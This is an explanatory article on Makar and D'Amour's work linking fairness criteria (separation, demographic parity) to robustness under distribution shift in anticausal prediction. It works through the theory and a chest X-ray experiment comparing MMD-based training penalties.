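# Makar and D'Amour on fairness and robustness when labels cause features

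## The prediction problem and the two goals

A fairness criterion for a classifier limits how its predictions may differ between groups of people, such as women and men. A classifier is robust to distribution shift if it keeps working on data unlike its training data, such as X-rays from a new hospital. Researchers have mostly pursued these aims separately. In *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) ask when a fairness constraint also makes a classifier robust.

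Their answer depends on what causes what. Suppose that a disease and a patient's sex both affect the X-ray from which a classifier predicts the disease. If the predictions have the same distribution for women and men among the sick, and also among the healthy, the classifier's expected loss stays constant when the link between sex and disease changes. But the best classifier with this constant loss will usually have different distributions of predictions for women and men overall.

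Makar came to the University of Michigan as a postdoctoral fellow in 2021 and joined its computer science faculty in 2023, according to the University of Michigan's *Maggie Makar receives NSF CAREER Award to develop machine learning models*. D'Amour was at Google Research when the two wrote the paper. They presented early versions at two workshops of the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one on principles of distribution shift and one on spurious correlations. They then posted the paper on arXiv in September 2022. The journal version, in Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), is dated December 2022, but the DBLP index and ML Anthology list it under 2023, so citations may give either year.

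Makar and D'Amour acknowledge that much of the theory is older, and credit several of the connections to two papers that D'Amour co-wrote, one of them with Makar as lead author. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, studied predictors whose output would stay the same if some irrelevant influence on the input had been different, and found that the statistical signature of such predictors depends on the causal direction. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, used the causal graph described below to train classifiers that avoid a known shortcut. Makar and D'Amour say their own contribution is to explain what these results mean in practice for someone choosing and enforcing a fairness criterion.

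### Predicting a cause from its effect

Some prediction runs from cause to effect, as when a doctor estimates the risk of heart disease from a patient's living conditions. A classifier that detects pneumonia on a chest X-ray predicts from effect to cause, because the disease produced the abnormal findings on the image. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) called this anticausal prediction in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. In their handwriting example, a person's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movements that produce the image, and a classifier recovers the 7 from that image.

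The causal direction matters because the two conditional distributions behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose Y is the label (1 for pneumonia, 0 for healthy) and X is the X-ray. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that P(X | Y), the mechanism by which the disease produces the image, has no reason to change when the disease becomes more or less common. But P(Y | X), which the classifier has to estimate, does change. Pneumonia looks much the same on a scan during an epidemic as at other times, but a cloudy patch is stronger evidence of pneumonia during the epidemic.

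Sex also leaves its mark on a chest X-ray. Write V for this protected attribute, with V=1 for women. The example comes from Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, who found that a neural network could identify a patient's sex from the image with an AUROC of 0.96. (AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

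This does no harm as long as sex and disease are unrelated in the training data. If they are related, the visible signs of sex become a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in training but whose link to the label can change in deployment. When Jabbour and colleagues made each of several attributes almost perfectly correlated with a diagnosis in training, the network often predicted the attribute instead of the diagnosis. In a milder case, with heart-failure data skewed towards older patients, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.66 on test data without the skew, while their own method reached 0.84.

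They also caution that some skews are real and lasting. Older adults get pneumonia more often, for example, and a model that learns this may predict better in every hospital. So calling a correlation a shortcut involves judging whether it will hold in deployment.

### The causal graph and its assumptions

Makar and D'Amour draw the problem as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The label Y has an arrow to X*, the part of the image that the disease directly affects, and X* has an arrow to the full image X. The attribute V, which is sex, also has an arrow to X. There is no arrow from V to X*, so X* doesn't depend on sex once Y is fixed. A dashed double-headed arrow joins Y and V because they are correlated, although neither causes the other.

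The authors use a dashed arrow because such correlations often come from an unobserved third variable, such as the environment in which someone collected the data. Veitch and colleagues distinguish correlations that arise from confounding, where a common cause influences both variables, from those that arise from selection, where the rule for including a case depends on both. For example, a film-review dataset that keeps only films with at least 100 reviews could link genre to rating by selection alone if horror films collect that many only when they are excellent.

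For the arrow from Y to X, the reason is simply medical: pneumonia is the true cause of the abnormal findings on the scan.

Makar and D'Amour also assume recoverability, which means that some function e satisfies X* = e(X), so the image always contains enough information to reconstruct the part the disease acted on. Nobody needs to know e in advance. They find recoverability plausible for X-rays because pneumonia and sex interact little in how they appear on the image. If some feature of one sex's anatomy hid the signs of pneumonia in certain images, e would not exist. They call the graph and recoverability "somewhat strong" assumptions and name settings where each fails, such as heart tracings, on which the same condition looks very different in a child and an adult.

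The last assumption is overlap, which means that every combination of Y and V must occur in the training data. A model trained on data with no sick men has no basis for its predictions about them, whatever the graph looks like. Makar and D'Amour therefore use overlap when they discuss training algorithms, but their population-level results do not depend on it.

Training requires V, but the finished classifier is a function f(X) of the image alone, so a hospital can run it without recording anyone's sex. The best-known repair method in the field, from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), instead adjusts a finished model's scores and requires each person's protected attribute at prediction time. Withholding V from the model achieves little in either case, because other features often encode the attribute redundantly, as Hardt and colleagues point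 out, and a chest X-ray encodes sex.

### A running example

The numbers for a worked example come from the authors' own experiment. They took a public X-ray collection and built a training set in which 30% of patients have pneumonia, 90% of the sick are women and 90% of the healthy are men:

P(Y=1) = 0.3 and P(V=1 | Y=1) = P(V=0 | Y=0) = 0.9

Multiplying out gives four groups: sick women make up 0.27 of the data, sick men 0.03, healthy women 0.07 and healthy men 0.63. So women are 34% of the patients, and 79% of them have pneumonia (0.27 out of 0.34). Among the men, 4.5% have it (0.03 out of 0.66).

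Makar and D'Amour created the skew on purpose, by leaving out many of the healthy women, to see whether a classifier would exploit it, so these figures should not be read as facts about pneumonia. A rule that ignores the lungs and labels every woman sick and every man healthy is right for 90% of these patients, compared with 70% for a rule that labels everyone healthy.

### Separation and independence

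The classifier's output f(X) is a predicted probability of pneumonia. A predictor satisfies separation if its output is independent of the protected attribute within each label class:

f(X) ⊥ V | Y

Among patients with pneumonia, the predictions then have the same distribution for women as for men, and likewise among healthy patients. The measurable check is equalized odds (EO), which compares averages:

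E[f(X) | V=0, Y=y] = E[f(X) | V=1, Y=y], for y = 0 and y = 1

A predictor satisfies independence if its output is independent of the attribute overall, with no conditioning on the label:

f(X) ⊥ V

Its check is demographic parity (DP):

E[f(X) | V=0] = E[f(X) | V=1]

Makar and D'Amour evaluate both checks on the training distribution.

The same names have a stricter sense elsewhere. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced equalized odds, defined it as the full conditional independence that Makar and D'Amour call separation. Comparing averages is a weaker check. Suppose a model gives every sick man a probability of 0.7, while half of the sick women get 0.5 and the other half 0.9. Both averages are 0.7, so the model passes the EO check among the sick. But a clinic that follows up everyone above 0.6 would catch all of the sick men and only half of the sick women. Separation rules this out because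 it requires men and women with the same true label to have the same distribution of scores, so any threshold selects the same share of each. Makar and D'Amour state their criteria for probabilities partly so that their analysis does not depend on the choice of threshold.

In the running example, a perfect classifier outputs 1 for every sick patient and 0 for every healthy one. It satisfies separation, since everyone with the same label gets the same output. But its average prediction is 0.79 for women and 0.045 for men, so it badly violates demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues raised the same objection in general terms, arguing that a perfect predictor can't satisfy demographic parity whenever the outcome is correlated with the group.

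Both criteria are oblivious, a term Hardt and colleagues use for criteria that anyone can check from the joint distribution of label, attribute and prediction, without knowing how the data arose. They proved that two situations with different causal structures, and different intuitive notions of fairness, can look identical to every oblivious test. Some other researchers respond by building causation into the definition of fairness. Makar and D'Amour instead keep the oblivious criteria and use causal knowledge to work out what follows from enforcing them.

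### Risk and the family of shifts

For the robustness side, the basic quantity is risk, the expected loss of a predictor on a distribution P:

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The loss ℓ is the logistic loss, which equals −log f(X) for a sick patient and −log(1 − f(X)) for a healthy one. With natural logarithms, the loss for a sick patient is about 0.11 when the prediction is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

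A claim of robustness means little until someone specifies the changes it covers. Makar and D'Amour consider every distribution of the form

P_s(X | X*, V) · P_s(X* | Y) · P_s(Y) · P_t(V | Y)

where the subscript s marks the training (source) distribution and t a target distribution. The first three factors stay as they were in training. Pneumonia affects the lungs in the same way, sex affects the image in the same way, and 30% of patients are sick. Only the last factor moves, and it may take any value. With binary variables this leaves two free numbers, the share of women among the sick and the share of women among the healthy, each anywhere from 0 to 1. The family therefore includes a hospital where nearly all of the pneumonia patients are men. A new scanner that changes how images look would fall outside it.

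Holding P(Y) fixed isolates the effect of the spurious correlation on risk. Veitch and colleagues note that a change in how common the label is alters a predictor's risk even when no spurious correlation exists. If a model has an average loss of 0.4 on sick patients and 0.1 on healthy ones, its risk rises as the proportion of sick patients rises, and this increase has nothing to do with sex. Makar and D'Amour say the idea extends to a changing P(Y) through a reweighted risk, though with more complicated notation.

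A predictor is risk invariant if its risk is the same on every distribution in this family. Any predictor that does not use features driven only by V is risk invariant, so if a predictor's risk varies across the family, the predictor is using such features as a shortcut.

The idealized distribution P° is the member of the family in which Y and V are independent, and it has a special role in the theory. Makar and colleagues define it by setting P°(V | Y) = P_s(V), so V keeps its training frequency but loses its connection to the label. Makar and D'Amour describe P° differently when they explain the X-ray example, saying that women and men are "equally likely" among the sick and also among the healthy. Taken literally, that is an even split by sex, which matches the definition only when women are half of the training data. In the running example they are 34%, so under P° women are 34% of the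 sick and 34% of the healthy.

| | Training data | P° | Even split by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick women | 0.27 | 0.102 | 0.15 |
| Sick men | 0.03 | 0.198 | 0.15 |
| Healthy women | 0.07 | 0.238 | 0.35 |
| Healthy men | 0.63 | 0.462 | 0.35 |
| Pneumonia rate among women | 79% | 30% | 30% |
| Pneumonia rate among men | 4.5% | 30% | 30% |
| Accuracy of guessing from sex alone | 90% | 56% | 50% |

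All three columns belong to the shift family, and Y and V are independent in the last two. The bottom row shows the result of relying on the shortcut. If the skew reversed, so that 90% of the sick were men and 90% of the healthy were women, the same guess would be right for only 10% of patients.

Risk invariance alone is easy to satisfy. A model that ignores the image and gives every patient a probability of 0.3 has a risk of about 0.61 on every distribution in the family, and it also satisfies separation and independence, but it is useless for diagnosis. Makar and D'Amour therefore target the optimal risk-invariant predictor, which has the lowest risk among all predictors whose risk is the same across the family.

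## Why separation gives stable risk and demographic parity does not

### Separation implies stable risk

A predictor's risk on any distribution in the shift family is an average over four kinds of patient: sick women, sick men, healthy women and healthy men. Write R_vy for the average loss among patients with sex v and label y, so that R_11 is the loss on sick women and R_01 the loss on sick men. Then

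R_Pt(f) = Σ_y P(Y=y) · [P_t(V=0 | Y=y) · R_0y + P_t(V=1 | Y=y) · R_1y]

The four losses have no subscript t because the family keeps P(X | Y, V) fixed, so a given classifier's scores for sick women, for example, have the same distribution in every hospital. Only the weights P_t(V | Y) can vary between hospitals.

Makar and D'Amour prove in Proposition 1 that any predictor satisfying separation on the training distribution is risk invariant. Under separation, sick women and sick men have the same distribution of scores. A sick patient's loss depends only on the score, so the two groups also have the same distribution of losses, and R_01 = R_11. By the same reasoning, R_00 = R_10. Each bracket in the formula above then averages two equal numbers, so the shares of women and men drop out. In the running example, the risk is 0.3 times the loss on the sick plus 0.7 times the loss on the healthy,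 whatever the mix of sexes.

This proof needs only P(Y) and P(X | Y, V) to stay fixed. It does not use X*, so it also works for the heart tracings on which age changes how a condition looks. It does need a little overlap, which the paper assumes only for training algorithms. If the training distribution contained no sick men, separation among the sick would hold trivially, and the loss on sick men in other distributions could be anything.

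The proof also needs full separation, not just a pass on the equalized odds check. The earlier model that gives every sick man 0.7, and sick women 0.5 or 0.9 equally often, passes that check among the sick. But its average loss is about 0.36 for the men and 0.40 for the women, because lowering a score from 0.7 to 0.5 adds more logistic loss than raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 removes. Its risk therefore rises slightly as the share of women among the sick rises.

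### A shortcut model against a separated one

Suppose a shortcut model has an average loss of 0.1 on patients whose sex fits the training pattern (sick women and healthy men) and 1.0 on everyone else. A separated model has a loss of 0.3 in all four groups. The scores and losses in this section are invented for illustration, and only the group frequencies come from Makar and D'Amour's experiment.

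If m is the share of patients who fit the pattern, the shortcut model's risk is 0.1m + 1.0(1 − m), or 1 − 0.9m.

| Share of patients who fit the pattern | Shortcut model | Separated model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (training data) | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.56 (P°) | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 (pattern reversed) | 0.91 | 0.30 |

The shortcut model is clearly better on data like the training data, including a validation set drawn from the same source. The two models tie when about 78% of patients fit the pattern. Below that, the separated model has lower risk, and the gap grows as the percentage falls.

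### The best risk-invariant predictor

A constant risk of 0.30 is less attractive if some other predictor has a constant risk of 0.15. Proposition 2 of Makar and D'Amour is that the best risk-invariant predictor is

f*(X) = E[Y | X*]

which is the probability of pneumonia given only the part of the image that the disease acts on, and that f* satisfies separation. Makar and colleagues had already proved the claim about the best predictor. The argument has four steps.

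1. The image contains enough information to compute f*. This is where recoverability comes in: since X* = e(X), f* can be written as E[Y | e(X)].
2. f* has the same risk on the whole family. Its predictions depend only on X*, and the family keeps P(Y) and P(X* | Y) fixed, so the joint distribution of prediction and label never changes.
3. On P°, no predictor of any kind has a lower risk than f*. The expected logistic loss is smallest when the prediction equals the true probability of disease given the whole image. In the training data an image carries information about disease in two ways, through the lungs and through the visible signs of sex. On P° sex is unrelated to disease, so once X* is known the rest of the image adds nothing, and E[Y | X] = E[Y | X*].
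4. Any other risk-invariant predictor has the same risk everywhere as it has on P°. It can't beat f* there, so it can't beat f* anywhere in the family.

The graph implies that any predictor computed from X* alone satisfies separation. Two paths connect X* to V, one through Y and one through X. Conditioning on Y blocks the first. The second is already blocked because X is a common effect of X* and V, and a common effect does not make its causes correlated unless we condition on it. So X*, and anything computed from it alone, is independent of V given Y.

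Because Step 3 covers every predictor, including those that exploit sex, it also implies the stronger result that f* has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors. A predictor's worst risk in the family is at least its risk on P°, which is at least the constant risk of f*. Veitch and colleagues proved a related result for predictors that meet their counterfactual criterion, as Makar and D'Amour note.

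If a cloudy patch is five times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one, and 30% of patients are sick, f* gives anyone with the patch a 0.68 probability of pneumonia. If the image also completely reveals sex, the predictor that is best on the training data instead starts from a pneumonia rate of 79% for women and 4.5% for men. It then gives a probability of 0.95 to a woman with the patch and 0.19 to a man with it.

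This can happen even when the model isn't given the patient's sex. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), including D'Amour, consider inputs that predict the group almost perfectly. The best predictor that uses only such an input behaves much like the best predictor that also uses the group. Chest X-rays come close to this case because a network can identify sex from them so well.

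### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Researchers have long debated how much a fairness constraint reduces predictive performance. Makar and D'Amour argue that it depends on the distribution used to measure performance.

On the training distribution, the best predictor is E[Y | X], which uses the signs of sex and generally fails separation, so a predictor that satisfies separation has to do worse there. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about methods that train a model's internal representation to hide the protected attribute. It calls these methods "futile" when performance is the goal and the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. It leaves open the possibility that they help under distribution shift, depending on the causal structure of the bias and on how much information about the attribute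 the inputs contain.

Requiring separation does not reduce performance relative to the best risk-invariant predictor, f*, because f* already satisfies separation. Someone who wanted only the best stable performance, regardless of fairness, would therefore still choose a predictor that satisfies separation.

This seems right, but the disagreement then becomes one about how likely a shift is. In the toy example, the separated model's risk is 0.11 higher than the shortcut model's on data like the training data. Suppose a hospital expects either no shift or a complete reversal, in which only 10% of patients fit the pattern. Its expected risk with the shortcut model is 0.19 plus 0.72 times the probability of reversal, so the separated model is better if that probability exceeds about 15%. A hospital that is confident the correlation will last would be accepting extra risk for protection it doesn't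 need.

Another drawback of f* is that the same score can correspond to different risks for women and men. Everyone with the cloudy patch scores 0.68, but in the training data 95% of the women with that patch are sick and only 19% of the men. f* therefore fails sufficiency, a third fairness criterion, which requires women and men with the same score to be equally likely to be sick. In one version of the paper, Makar and D'Amour remark that separation and sufficiency conflict. While sex and disease are correlated, only a perfect predictor can satisfy both. Pfohl and colleagues find that, unlike f*, the best predictor that uses the group as an input always satisfies sufficiency on the distribution it was fitted to, but it is not guaranteed to satisfy separation.

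Whether this trade-off is reasonable depends on whether the classifier should use the correlation between sex and disease. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proposes that a domain expert decide which causal pathways in the data are fair. Under this proposal, the fairest model is the one that performs best on a possibly hypothetical dataset without the unfair pathways. If the expert judges the link between sex and pneumonia in the training data to be unfair, P° is such a dataset and f* is the best model on it.

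### Stable risk without separation

Proposition 1 runs from separation to risk invariance. The reverse fails, and the risk formula shows by how much. Let q_y be the share of women in label class y. The formula becomes

R_Pt(f) = Σ_y P(Y=y) · [R_0y + q_y · (R_1y − R_0y)]

The shift family lets q_1 and q_0 take any values between 0 and 1, so the risk is constant exactly when R_0y = R_1y in both classes. Risk invariance therefore means equal average loss for women and men among the sick, and equal average loss among the healthy. (Both shares have to vary freely. If they could only move together, a gap among the sick might cancel an opposite gap among the healthy.)

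Equal average loss is a much weaker condition than equal distributions of scores. Suppose a model gives every sick man a score of 0.5, and gives sick women either 0.8 or 0.3125, equally often. The men's average loss is −log 0.5, about 0.693. The women's is the average of −log 0.8 and −log 0.3125, which is also 0.693, because 0.8 × 0.3125 = 0.25 = 0.5². If every healthy patient scores 0.1, the model is risk invariant. But a clinic that follows up everyone above 0.6 would catch half the sick women and none of the sick men. The model fails even the weaker equalized odds check, since the sick women's scores average 0.556 and the sick men's average 0.5.

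So a model can use sex, treat the sexes quite differently and still have a constant risk. Pfohl and colleagues make a similar point about comparing performance across groups. If scores and labels are jointly independent of the group, every average metric computed from them is equal across groups, but equality on one metric does not establish joint independence.

Separation also does not make overall performance equal. A model that satisfies separation might have an average loss of 0.4 on the sick and 0.1 on the healthy, for both women and men. On the training data, its average loss would then be 0.34 for women and 0.11 for men, because far more of the women are sick. An audit that compared only these averages would flag a problem, even though an audit within each label class would find none.

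Makar and D'Amour describe separation and risk invariance as having a "practical near-equivalence" in this setting. They prove that separation implies risk invariance. In the other direction, they claim only that algorithms for obtaining risk-invariant predictors with good performance produce predictors that approximately satisfy separation. They base this claim on their experiment and on Proposition 2, which concerns only the best risk-invariant predictor. Not every risk-invariant predictor satisfies separation, as the example above shows.

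Good risk-invariant predictors are likely to be close to separated, for a reason the paper doesn't spell out. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a predictor's risk on P° exceeds that of f* by at least twice the mean squared difference between their predictions. A predictor whose risk is within 0.02 of the best possible therefore differs from f* by at most 0.1 in root mean square. The counterexample's risk is much further from the best possible. It gives every healthy patient a score of 0.1 and every sick patient a higher one, so its scores already distinguish the two groups perfectly, and replacing them with 0 and 1 would reduce the loss to zero.

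However, the bound is an average over all patients. Sick women are only about 10% of P°, and for them alone the same calculation allows a difference of up to 0.31. A low and stable overall risk is therefore decent evidence of separation, but it doesn't replace checking the scores within each label class.

### The conflict with demographic parity

Proposition 3 is about independence, the criterion behind demographic parity. Let a_1 be a separated predictor's average score for the sick and a_0 its average for the healthy. Separation makes these averages the same for both sexes, so the average score for sex v is

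E[f(X) | V=v] = a_0 + (a_1 − a_0) · P(Y=1 | V=v)

Subtracting the men's average from the women's gives

(a_1 − a_0) · [P(Y=1 | V=1) − P(Y=1 | V=0)]

This is zero only if sex and disease are uncorrelated, which makes the bracket zero, or if the predictor gives the sick and the healthy the same average score, which makes a_1 − a_0 zero. Makar and D'Amour exclude the second case by assumption. The assumption is mild because, for f*, a_1 − a_0 equals the variance of the predictions divided by P(Y=1)P(Y=0), which is positive unless f* gives everyone the same score. So when sex and disease are correlated, a useful f* violates demographic parity and therefore independence.

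Makar and D'Amour state the result slightly too broadly, for every distribution in the family other than P°. The version of the running example with an even split by sex has a different share of women from P°, but sex and disease are unrelated there too, and f* satisfies independence on it. Their proof covers only the correlated cases.

In the running example, if a separated predictor averages 0.8 on the sick and 0.1 on the healthy, it averages about 0.66 for women and 0.13 for men. The whole gap arises because 79% of women and 4.5% of men have pneumonia.

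Making the two averages match means lowering women's scores or raising men's, and a classifier that sees only the image has to detect signs of sex in it to do this. Suppose training moves both averages to 0.31, the overall mean, while healthy women stay at 0.1 and sick men at 0.8. Sick women then have to average 0.36 and healthy men 0.29. The model now treats a female-looking image as evidence against pneumonia, which is the reverse of the shortcut. Makar and D'Amour saw this reversal in their X-ray experiment.

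The resulting risk is higher and less stable. If every patient receives the average score for their group, the parity model has a risk of 0.50 on the training data and 0.18 when the pattern reverses. The separated predictor it started from has a risk of 0.14 on both. In a related result for linear models, Makar and colleagues prove that when the training distribution is not P°, requiring the overall difference between groups to be zero excludes the best risk-invariant predictor from the models training can choose.

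Demographic parity doesn't hold after the shift either. When the pattern reverses, the parity model's average score is about 0.11 for women and 0.69 for men, although the two were equal in training. A model that satisfies separation in training satisfies it at every hospital in the family, because separation compares patients with the same label, and the distribution of scores for each combination of label and sex never changes. Demographic parity also depends on how many women and men are sick, which is what varies between hospitals.

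## Training methods and the chest X-ray experiment

A network trained in the ordinary way on the skewed X-rays learns the shortcut, so training needs an added penalty to discourage it. Makar and D'Amour compare three penalties that grow when the network treats women and men differently. All three use the same measure of difference but apply it to different sets of patients.

### Measuring the difference between two groups

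The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two distributions P and Q it is

MMD(P, Q) = sup over ω in Ω of ( E_P[ω(Z)] − E_Q[ω(Z)] )

where Ω is a set of functions and the supremum finds the one whose averages differ most. If Ω is rich enough, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Take the earlier model that gives every sick man 0.7 and gives sick women 0.5 or 0.9 equally often. The average scores match, but the function (z − 0.7)² averages 0 for the men and 0.04 for the women, so a rich Ω exposes the difference.

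Makar and D'Amour use a set of functions for which the MMD can be estimated from pairwise similarities alone. The estimated squared MMD is the average similarity between two women, plus the average similarity between two men, minus twice the average similarity between a woman and a man. Similarity is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as the values get further apart, at a rate that depends on a bandwidth γ.

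A network turns the image into a list of numbers φ(x), its representation, and a final step h turns that list into a probability, so f(x) = h(φ(x)). Makar and D'Amour follow earlier work in penalizing differences in φ between groups. If φ has the same distribution for two groups, so does f, since f depends on the image only through φ.

### Three penalties

C-MMD, the conditional penalty, enforces separation directly. Training minimizes

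(1/n) Σ_i ℓ(h(φ(x_i)), y_i) + α · Σ_y MMD²(φ for men with label y, φ for women with label y)

The first term is the usual average loss. The second compares sick women with sick men and healthy women with healthy men, and α sets how much these differences count. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, includes this method under the name MinDiff.

M-MMD, the marginal penalty, enforces independence. It keeps the same loss but compares all women with all men, whatever their labels.

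WM-MMD, the weighted marginal penalty, also compares all women with all men, but first reweights the patients so that sex and disease are unrelated. Makar and colleagues introduced it, and its objective is

Σ_i u_i · ℓ(h(φ(x_i)), y_i) + α · MMD²(weighted φ for men, weighted φ for women)

The weight of a patient with label y and sex v is

u(y, v) = P(Y=y) · P(V=v) / P(Y=y, V=v)

The numerator is how common such patients would be if sex and disease were independent, and the denominator is how common they are in training. For sick men in the running example, the ratio is 0.3 × 0.66 / 0.03 = 6.6.

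| | Share of training data | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick women | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.102 |
| Sick men | 0.03 | 6.6 | 0.198 |
| Healthy women | 0.07 | 3.4 | 0.238 |
| Healthy men | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.462 |

The last column is the idealized distribution P°, so a weighted average over the training data estimates an average on P°.

A toy example shows what each penalty does. Suppose an image contains two features, d and s. Feature d averages 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones, regardless of sex, and s averages 1 for women and 0 for men, regardless of disease. The model's score is w_d·d + w_s·s, and for simplicity each penalty compares only average scores.

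Within a label class, women and men differ by w_s, so C-MMD pushes w_s to zero and the model does not use sex. Over the whole training set they differ by 0.75·w_d + w_s, because 79% of the women are sick and only 4.5% of the men. M-MMD can make this difference zero by setting w_s to −0.75·w_d, which counts female features as evidence against pneumonia. WM-MMD weights the patients so that 30% of each sex is sick, which cancels the disease term and leaves a difference of w_s. It therefore gets the same result as C-MMD without splitting patients by label.

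### A weaker condition than separation

WM-MMD is designed to make predictions independent of sex on P°, a property Makar and D'Amour call "ideal distribution independence". Every separated predictor has this property because the same proportion of women and men are sick on P°.

The converse is false. Suppose a model flags 80% of women with pneumonia and 10% of women without it, but 45% of men with pneumonia and 25% of men without it. On P°, 30% of women and 30% of men have pneumonia, so the model flags 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31% of women and 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 25% = 31% of men. The overall rates match even though the model is much worse at finding pneumonia in men.

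The weighted loss rules out such a model because it counts men at their full P° share, so poor detection among them raises the loss substantially. The best risk-invariant predictor f* has the lowest loss of any predictor on P° and satisfies the independence condition. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing the WM-MMD objective would lead to f*.

But so would minimizing the weighted loss alone, with no penalty. The argument for the penalty is that real datasets are finite. In the toy model, the penalty holds w_s near zero, so the data only have to determine w_d. Without it, the model has to learn that sex is irrelevant from the few sick men and healthy women in the data. Makar and colleagues formalize this for linear models by bounding the complexity of the models that training can choose and how far risk can vary across the shift family. They also conclude that training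 with the penalty makes better use of limited data even when no shortcut is present.

### Small batches and large weights

Makar and D'Amour train on batches of 64 images. An average batch has about 17 sick women, 2 sick men, 4 or 5 healthy women and 40 healthy men. C-MMD therefore compares the distribution of φ among sick men with that among sick women using about two sick men. If batches are random, about 14% contain no sick men.

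The estimator makes this worse because it includes each patient's similarity to himself, which is always 1. With two sick men, half of the man-to-man comparisons are self-comparisons, so the estimated MMD will usually be well above zero even if the true distributions match.

WM-MMD compares about 22 women with 42 men, but the weights reduce the effective sample size. A standard formula, (Σu)²/Σu², gives about 9 women and 17 men. That is still much larger than a sample of two, but the method still depends on rare patients, since the two sick men carry 30% of the men's total weight.

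The problem also gets worse as the skew grows. If 99% of the sick were women and 99% of the healthy were men, each sick man would have a weight of about 70, and more than 80% of batches would contain no sick men. Makar and D'Amour acknowledge that highly variable weights can destabilize the penalty, and they don't claim that WM-MMD is always the better choice.

### Choosing the settings

Someone still has to pick α and γ. The validation patients have the same skew as the training patients, so choosing the settings with the lowest ordinary validation loss would tend to favor models that use the shortcut. The authors follow a procedure from Makar and colleagues with two steps:

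1. Split the validation data into five parts, compute the model's own version of the MMD on each, and use a t-test to check whether the average differs from zero. Discard any setting for which it does.
2. Among the remaining settings, choose the one with the lowest logistic loss.

The first step can miss a real difference. With only five values, a noisy MMD estimate can pass more easily than a precise one. This could let through a model that still uses sex, particularly with C-MMD, whose estimates are the noisiest.

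### How the experiment works

CheXpert is a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, with labels for 12 lung conditions. Makar and D'Amour kept patients who definitely had pneumonia or definitely had none of the conditions. They left out people with other lung problems, such as a collapsed or fluid-filled lung, because these can look like pneumonia on a scan. This left 21,232 studies, with 70% used for training and validation and 30% for testing. They then dropped many of the healthy women to create the training skew of the running example.

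Makar and D'Amour trained four models, three with a different penalty each and an ordinary network (DNN) with none. They started all four from DenseNet-121, an image network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained them for 50 epochs, or passes through the data.

In all six test distributions, 30% of patients are sick. The distributions differ in the match rate μ, which is both the share of women among the sick and the share of men among the healthy, and is set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 or 0.95. Training used 0.9, so 0.95 is slightly more skewed than the training data and 0.1 reverses the pattern.

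The authors then compute three numbers for each model, all of which are better when lower:

- The robustness gap is the highest risk on the six test distributions minus the lowest.
- The EO violation is the difference between women's and men's average scores within a label class, taking the class where it is larger.
- The DP violation is the difference between women's and men's average scores overall.

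They measure the two violations on test data with the same skew as the training data.

Makar and D'Amour created the shift by resampling, so the sick women in every test distribution come from the same pool, and likewise for the other groups. The assumption that P(X | Y, V) stays fixed therefore holds by construction. The experiment can test whether the training methods achieve the results stated in the propositions when this main assumption holds, but not whether it holds for shifts between real hospitals.

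The six distributions also cover only part of the shift family, because the two shares never vary independently. Suppose a model's average loss is higher for women than for men, by 0.07 among the sick and 0.03 among the healthy. As μ rises, the sick group gains women and the healthy group loses them, and the effects on average loss cancel (0.3 × 0.07 = 0.7 × 0.03). This model would have a robustness gap of zero without being risk invariant.

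### What happened

Makar and D'Amour first plot each model's AUROC across the six distributions. The DNN has the highest AUROC on data like the training data, but its performance falls quickly as the correlation weakens and reverses. C-MMD also relies on sex, though less than the DNN. M-MMD relies on it in the opposite direction, as in the toy model. WM-MMD does worse than the DNN and C-MMD on data like the training data, but better than both on the distributions least like the training data.

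One version of the paper also gives the other measures as numbers, with standard deviations in parentheses:

| Model | EO violation | Robustness gap | DP violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WM-MMD | 0.02 (0.01) | 0.01 (0.045) | 0.06 (0.006) |
| M-MMD | 0.04 (0.006) | 0.05 (0.029) | 0.01 (0.004) |
| C-MMD | 0.15 (0.041) | 0.23 (0.045) | 0.31 (0.018) |
| DNN | 0.45 (0.048) | 1.21 (0.09) | 0.53 (0.021) |

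The DNN's gap is so large that its risk on the worst test distribution must be at least 1.21, since risk can't be negative. Ignoring the image and giving everyone a 0.3 probability of pneumonia results in a risk of 0.61, about half as much.

The first two columns rank the models in the same order, which fits the claim that separation and stable risk go together. The evidence that demographic parity is different is weaker here. M-MMD has a lower DP violation than WM-MMD but a larger robustness gap, and the gaps of 0.05 and 0.01 are close compared with their standard deviations. The authors report that the difference is significant in a t-test (p < 0.001), but they don't explain what they counted as an observation. If they used the 1,000 bootstrap samples behind the standard deviations, the p-value means little, since drawing more samples would shrink it without adding any patients. The reversed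 dependence on sex in the AUROC plot seems to be better evidence against M-MMD.

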